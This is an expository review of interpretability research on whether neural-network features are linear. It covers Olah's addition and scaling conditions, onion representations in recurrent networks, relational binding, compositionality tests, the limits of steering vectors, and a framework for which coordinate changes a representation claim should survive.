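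The correlations can arise even when the months don't appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months and trained word embeddings on the rest. The circle survived when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the time of year, a continuous quantity that affects how often many other words appear near each month. So the circle can reflect something continuous in the world even if the network stores only twelve separate words.

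### Values that do not scale

Correlations cannot explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a number such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. A linear function can read either kind. Twelve detectors for month names are presence-coding, and their arrangement depends on which months occur together. With value-coding, the arrangement follows directly from the numbers. For example, plotting latitude against longitude gives a map.

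To produce value-coding features, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities. Given two cities, it had to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so there were no patterns of co-occurrence to learn. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22.4% when they removed only those directions, so the network evidently relies mostly on the coordinates.

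They suggest that such features may conflict with mathematical linearity, because scaling a value produces a different value rather than a stronger version of the same one. Honolulu lies at 21.3° N, 157.9° W. Doubling both numbers gives 42.6° N, 315.8° W, which is in the Caucasus.

Their other example, the cosine of an angle, is less of a problem for Olah. Doubling a cosine by itself can give an impossible value. But if the feature is the angle, its cosine and sine scale together, and the angle stays the same. So scaling fails here only if the cosine and sine count as two features. For the map, scaling fails even if the coordinates count as one feature, because distance from zero is part of a city's position.

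A possible reply, which neither Olah nor Prieto and colleagues make, is that the network could add a dimension for intensity. It would represent a city as

(r, r × latitude, r × longitude),

where r is the intensity. Honolulu at intensity 1 is (1, 21.3, −157.9), and doubling it gives (2, 42.6, −315.8). Dividing the last two numbers by the first returns Honolulu's coordinates, so every city has its own ray and the scaling condition holds. The cone that Engels and colleagues describe has the same form, with the cosine and sine of the day's angle in place of latitude and longitude.

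The reply shows that Olah's definition can accommodate a map, but a linear probe cannot recover the latitude when r varies, because it returns r × latitude. A network that compared cities by subtraction would also place some of them wrongly. Seattle, at 47.6° N, would count as 23.8 at half intensity and appear to lie south of Miami, which is at 25.8° N, at full intensity. To avoid this, the network would have to divide by r, which is not a linear operation.

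There is also no evidence that the city network uses this code. Every city in the experiment was fully present, so r would always have been 1, and a constant coordinate looks the same as the fixed offset b. The reply would be true of a real network only if an uncertain mention of a city shrank all three numbers together.

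## Tests of addition and scaling, and the dispute over the hypothesis

The map of US cities does not show whether trained networks break Olah's scaling condition. The condition fails more clearly in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers used in today's language models.

### Onion representations

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time, updating a single vector, its state, with each token. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). When the repetition starts, the state has to contain the whole sequence. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without an error.

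The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and copied the dimensions for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the sequence with exactly those tokens exchanged. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither method worked in the smallest networks.

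The explanation came from the networks' gates, which control how much each new token changes the state. In small networks the gates close gradually, so later tokens enter at a smaller scale. The state is then roughly a sum of token vectors, each shrunk by a factor that depends on its position. The network outputs the token with the largest vector, receives that token as its next input and subtracts its vector, leaving the next token's vector as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To test it, they learned one vector per token and a scale for each position, then replaced a token by subtracting its scaled vector and adding another token's vector at the same scale. The table shows the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

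| Size of state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In a made-up case with two tokens, Olah's addition condition holds but his scaling condition fails. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and let the first position have scale 1 and the second 0.1. The sequence "a b" is then (1, 0.1), and "b a" is (0.1, 1). Addition holds because each state is a sum of one vector per position. But a in the second position is (0.1, 0), which under the scaling condition should mean a faint or doubtful a in the first position. The network uses a vector's length to store position, so length can't also stand for intensity. Film lengths stored as distances along one line fail the scaling condition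 for the same reason.

Treating the 30 tokens as the features and ignoring position makes every state a weighted sum of 30 fixed directions, as the 2022 formula requires, but the strengths then encode position. With a third position at scale 0.01, the sequence "a b a" gives a strength of 1.01 for a. The digits record where a occurred, so doubling the strength to 2.02 would not mean more of a. Elhage and colleagues thought networks were unlikely to make wide use of a similar packed code, which used decimal digits.

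The real networks are less tidy than this example. The onion intervention allows a separate scale for each entry of the state, so a token's vector can change direction as well as shrink from one position to the next. This is probably why the intervention also works in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so the 0.94 in the last row is not evidence of an onion there. The evidence for an onion is stronger in the small networks, because the subspace methods failed. At size 64, linear and ordinary nonlinear probes also failed to read the sequence from the state in one go, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time was 98% accurate.

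Small networks use onions partly because they lack room. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a network needs 270 directions to give each combination its own, while an onion needs only 30. Lack of room can't be the whole reason, because networks of the same small size used linear subspaces when they did not receive their own outputs as inputs, which they would need to peel the onion.

This is a counterexample to scaling, but a narrow one. An onion can be read only in order, which would not suit a model that may need any stored fact at any moment. Csordás and colleagues also tested no transformers, though they suggest that large language models might face similar pressure, because those models represent many features in comparatively few dimensions. Normalisation would not prevent onions in a transformer, since rescaling the whole vector leaves the ratios between the onion's layers unchanged.

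### Which property belongs to which object

Position-specific subspaces and onions both solve a version of the binding problem, which is how a network records which things go together. A plain sum of features cannot distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas collected mechanisms for making this distinction.

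The simplest uses two fixed matrices, A and B, and represents the ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

Suppose "duck" is (1, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1). Let A put the upper animal in the first two of four coordinates and B put the lower animal in the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two slots can also share coordinates. If A and B are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, they map the same animal to nearly orthogonal directions, and a probe can still read each slot with a little more noise.

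This mechanism satisfies both of Olah's conditions if "duck on top" and "duck underneath" count as separate features. Their vectors add, and a fainter duck gives a shorter vector. The onion is the special case in which the matrices only shrink their inputs, so the slots differ only in length and the scaling condition fails.

A sparse autoencoder trained on sums of this kind would probably find 2m vectors for m concepts, and nothing in its dictionary would show that they come in pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for steering it. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a rotated copy of the previous token's. A probe for toxic text, trained only on examples that end in a harmless word, would find the rotated version of the "toxic" vector. Subtracting that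 version would remove the record of the previous word's toxicity but leave the current word's in place. Wattenberg and Viégas consider this mechanism plausible but do not report observing it.

Their other mechanisms fit the definition less well. Tensor binding multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The product of "duck" and "on top" is not the sum of a duck vector and an on-top vector, so addition fails for those two features, although it holds if each bound pair counts as one feature. A relation can also be spread over several tokens. In the language model BERT, the distance between two words in the sentence's parse tree can be recovered from the difference between their vectors. Olah's conditions apply to a single activation vector, so they do not cover a relation that exists only between two vectors.

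### Direct tests of addition

If features add, researchers should be able to predict the vector for a new combination from the vectors for its parts. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested this on 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset, labelled with concepts such as "location" and "theater name". The sentences contained 90 combinations of 47 concepts. The researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. They then left one combination out, fitted one vector per concept to the remaining averages, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing average.

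The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time for a small sentence model called SBERT, 57% for an OpenAI embedding model and 52% for Llama 2. With shuffled labels, the rate was 4–5%. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.78 for SBERT and the OpenAI model, against 0.49 with shuffled labels, and 0.94 for Llama 2, against 0.82. The shuffled baseline is essential because an untrained BERT model, whose sentence vectors were nearly identical, scored 0.988 with both correct and shuffled labels.

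Guo and colleagues ran the same test on two other kinds of vector. One set came from the film ratings of 6,040 people, averaged into 14 groups by gender and age. Predictions for a missing group had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its actual vector. The other set contained word2vec vectors for 278 words built from a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily". The similarity for these words was only 0.44, but this was better than every shuffled run.

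These results show more addition than chance would produce, but they are weaker evidence about what networks do internally than they appear to be. For SBERT and Llama, the sentence vector is an average of token vectors, so some additivity is built in. SBERT's input layer, before any processing of context, already reached 59%, the same as its final layer. The middle layers did somewhat better, peaking at 66%. The concepts are also either present or absent, so the test doesn't measure scaling.

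Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a case where addition fails inside a transformer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution's mean and spread. The activations for means from 300 to 700, at a fixed spread of 100, lay on one curve, and those for spreads from 20 to 200, at a fixed mean of 500, lay on another. If mean and spread were separate features that add, these two curves would determine the vector for every other combination. For example, the vector for a mean of 600 and a spread of 50 would be the point for (500, 100), plus the shift along the first curve from 500 to 600, plus the shift along the second from 100 to 50. The predicted points clearly missed the true ones in the paper's plot, but the paper doesn't report the size of the error.

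Olah's definition allows a defender to answer that mean and spread are one two-dimensional feature, "the distribution", whose vectors need not split into two parts. But the same reply would work against any failure of addition, and using it every time would leave a single enormous feature. A test can therefore show that addition fails only if something other than the test determines what counts as one feature. The statistical criterion of Engels and colleagues could do that. If mean and spread vary independently in the data, they are two features, and addition fails here.

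### Longer steering vectors

The researcher chooses the length of the added vector, so steering appears to test scaling directly, but the effect grows with length only within limits. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier findings that small additions can have almost no effect while large ones produce degenerate output. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that high strengths degrade text and that the same vector can help on one prompt and backfire on another. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found steering more reliable where the training examples differed in a consistent direction, which suggests that a single vector is a poor approximation for some behaviours.

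None of this refutes intensity as scaling, which concerns how a model represents a feature, not how strongly its output responds. Normalisation alone would make the response nonlinear, even if the representation were perfectly linear. Suppose the activation has length 10, the steering vector is at right angles to it, and their sum is rescaled to length 1. Doubling the steering vector's length from 1 to 2 raises its contribution from 0.10 to 0.20, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises the contribution only from 0.89 to 0.97. That second doubling also shrinks the original activation's contribution from 0.45 to 0.24.

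The linear approximation can be useful for moderate additions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the output after steering as roughly the original output plus the effect of the steering vector alone. It uses this approximation to score how well a concept at each layer lines up with the model's output. A concept's best score predicted its largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, only a nonlinear probe could detect factual concepts, and steering had no effect. The correlations measure how well the score predicts which concepts can be steered, not whether doubling a vector's length doubles its effect.

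A direct test of scaling would vary the certainty of the input. In the closest test, by Gupta and colleagues, Llama's weekday activations moved inwards as the stated odds between two days became more even.

### What the counterexamples refute

Engels and colleagues narrowed their claim. The first version of their paper used "nonlinear features" for curved and fractal shapes in toy models, and its title said that not all features were linear. The published title says only that not all features are *one-dimensionally* linear. They also separate two ideas in the introduction, that features are one-dimensional and that activations are sums of features, and dispute only the first.

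Csordás and colleagues also divide the hypothesis in two, but their claims are that features are directions and that features are one-dimensional. They say Olah considers the first more significant, though his essay for Anthropic gives priority to addition and scaling. They count the onion as nonlinear because its positions do not have separate directions, while by Olah's definition it is nonlinear because length does not stand for intensity. The onion is a counterexample either way, whereas a weekday circle is a counterexample only if features must be directions.

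How much a counterexample refutes also depends on how general the hypothesis is. In August 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Lee and colleagues use this distinction in their survey and list onions, weekday circles, and the spirals that language models use for numbers in addition as counterexamples to the strong form. They regard the weak form as nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features they claim are linear.

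Their list is correct for the strong form as worded, but Olah's definition already allows for the circle. His essay does not account for the onion, which appeared a month later. But he writes that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive", so a failure in one small network would not by itself justify abandoning the approach.

Lee and colleagues want to replace both forms with a testable claim about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an average error below a chosen tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question, which requires an intervention to answer. They argue that without these details, researchers use evidence from one setting to justify methods in another. For example, the main theoretical arguments for linear representations apply only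 to a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers.

The proposal makes claims precise but changes their meaning. If the feature is "which of the seven days", the weekday circle passes the new test, because when one weighted sum is taken along each day's vector, the correct day always gets the highest score. If the feature is the day's number from 0 to 6, the circle fails. So a shape that the survey lists as nonlinear can count as linear under the survey's own definition.

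Lee and colleagues' definition also doesn't test for addition or scaling. Suppose a network represents French as (1, 0, 0), formality as (0, 1, 0), formal French as (0, 0, 1), and text that is neither as zero. The probe (1, 0, 1) detects French without error, and (0, 1, 1) does the same for formality. Both features meet the definition, but the vector for formal French is not the sum of the vectors for French and formality. Their definition is close to the linear readability that Olah left out.

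### When two representations count as the same

If someone changed the coordinates of a network's activations and adjusted the next layer to undo the change, the network would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that even an otherwise complete claim about the representation has to specify which changes of coordinates leave it true. Mathematicians call such a collection of reversible changes a group, and they call the way it transforms vectors, probes or subspaces the group's action.

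They compare three groups of transformations. The largest, the affine group, allows any invertible matrix and any shift, so it preserves straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces but not angles or lengths. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling, so it preserves angles as well. The isometry group also excludes rescaling, so it preserves lengths too. A complete claim specifies the group, the kind of object that represents the feature, the procedure that finds it and the property it is supposed to have.

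They use Olah's essay to separate dimension from linearity. A feature with k dimensions is a k-dimensional subspace, or a line when k is 1, and an invertible matrix maps it to another subspace of the same dimension. Whether a feature has one dimension or several therefore depends on the feature itself and isn't determined by linearity.

Yao and colleagues do not apply the framework to Olah's two conditions, but both addition and scaling hold under the largest of the three groups. Doubling the first coordinate of the weekday plane, for example, moves Monday from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and Tuesday from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.25, 0.78). The vector for a half-certain Tuesday is still half as long as the vector for a certain one, and the day's vector still adds to the vector for French. But the circle becomes an ellipse, the angle between Monday and Tuesday drops from 51 to 32 degrees, and equally certain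 days now have vectors of different lengths. Preserving near-orthogonality and the roundness of a circle requires the similarity group, and comparing the intensity of two different days by length also requires a fixed scale for each direction.

The same problem affects steering. Yao and colleagues point out that some methods normalise their steering vectors and others don't, so "strength 2" can mean different things in different papers. They also discuss a well-known study of how models refuse requests. The researchers in that study added a vector to the activations, so its length mattered, and separately removed the vector's direction from the activations, which didn't depend on its length. They reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but object that a vector and a direction are different mathematical objects.

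One reply is that training produces one particular network, and its angles and lengths are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that researchers who want to generalise must show that the geometry recurs in other training runs. Their strongest example of arbitrary geometry comes from inside attention heads, where one can change the coordinates of two sets of vectors together without affecting the output. The weekday circles lie in the main activation vectors, which this change does not alter, so the example is not an objection to the circles.
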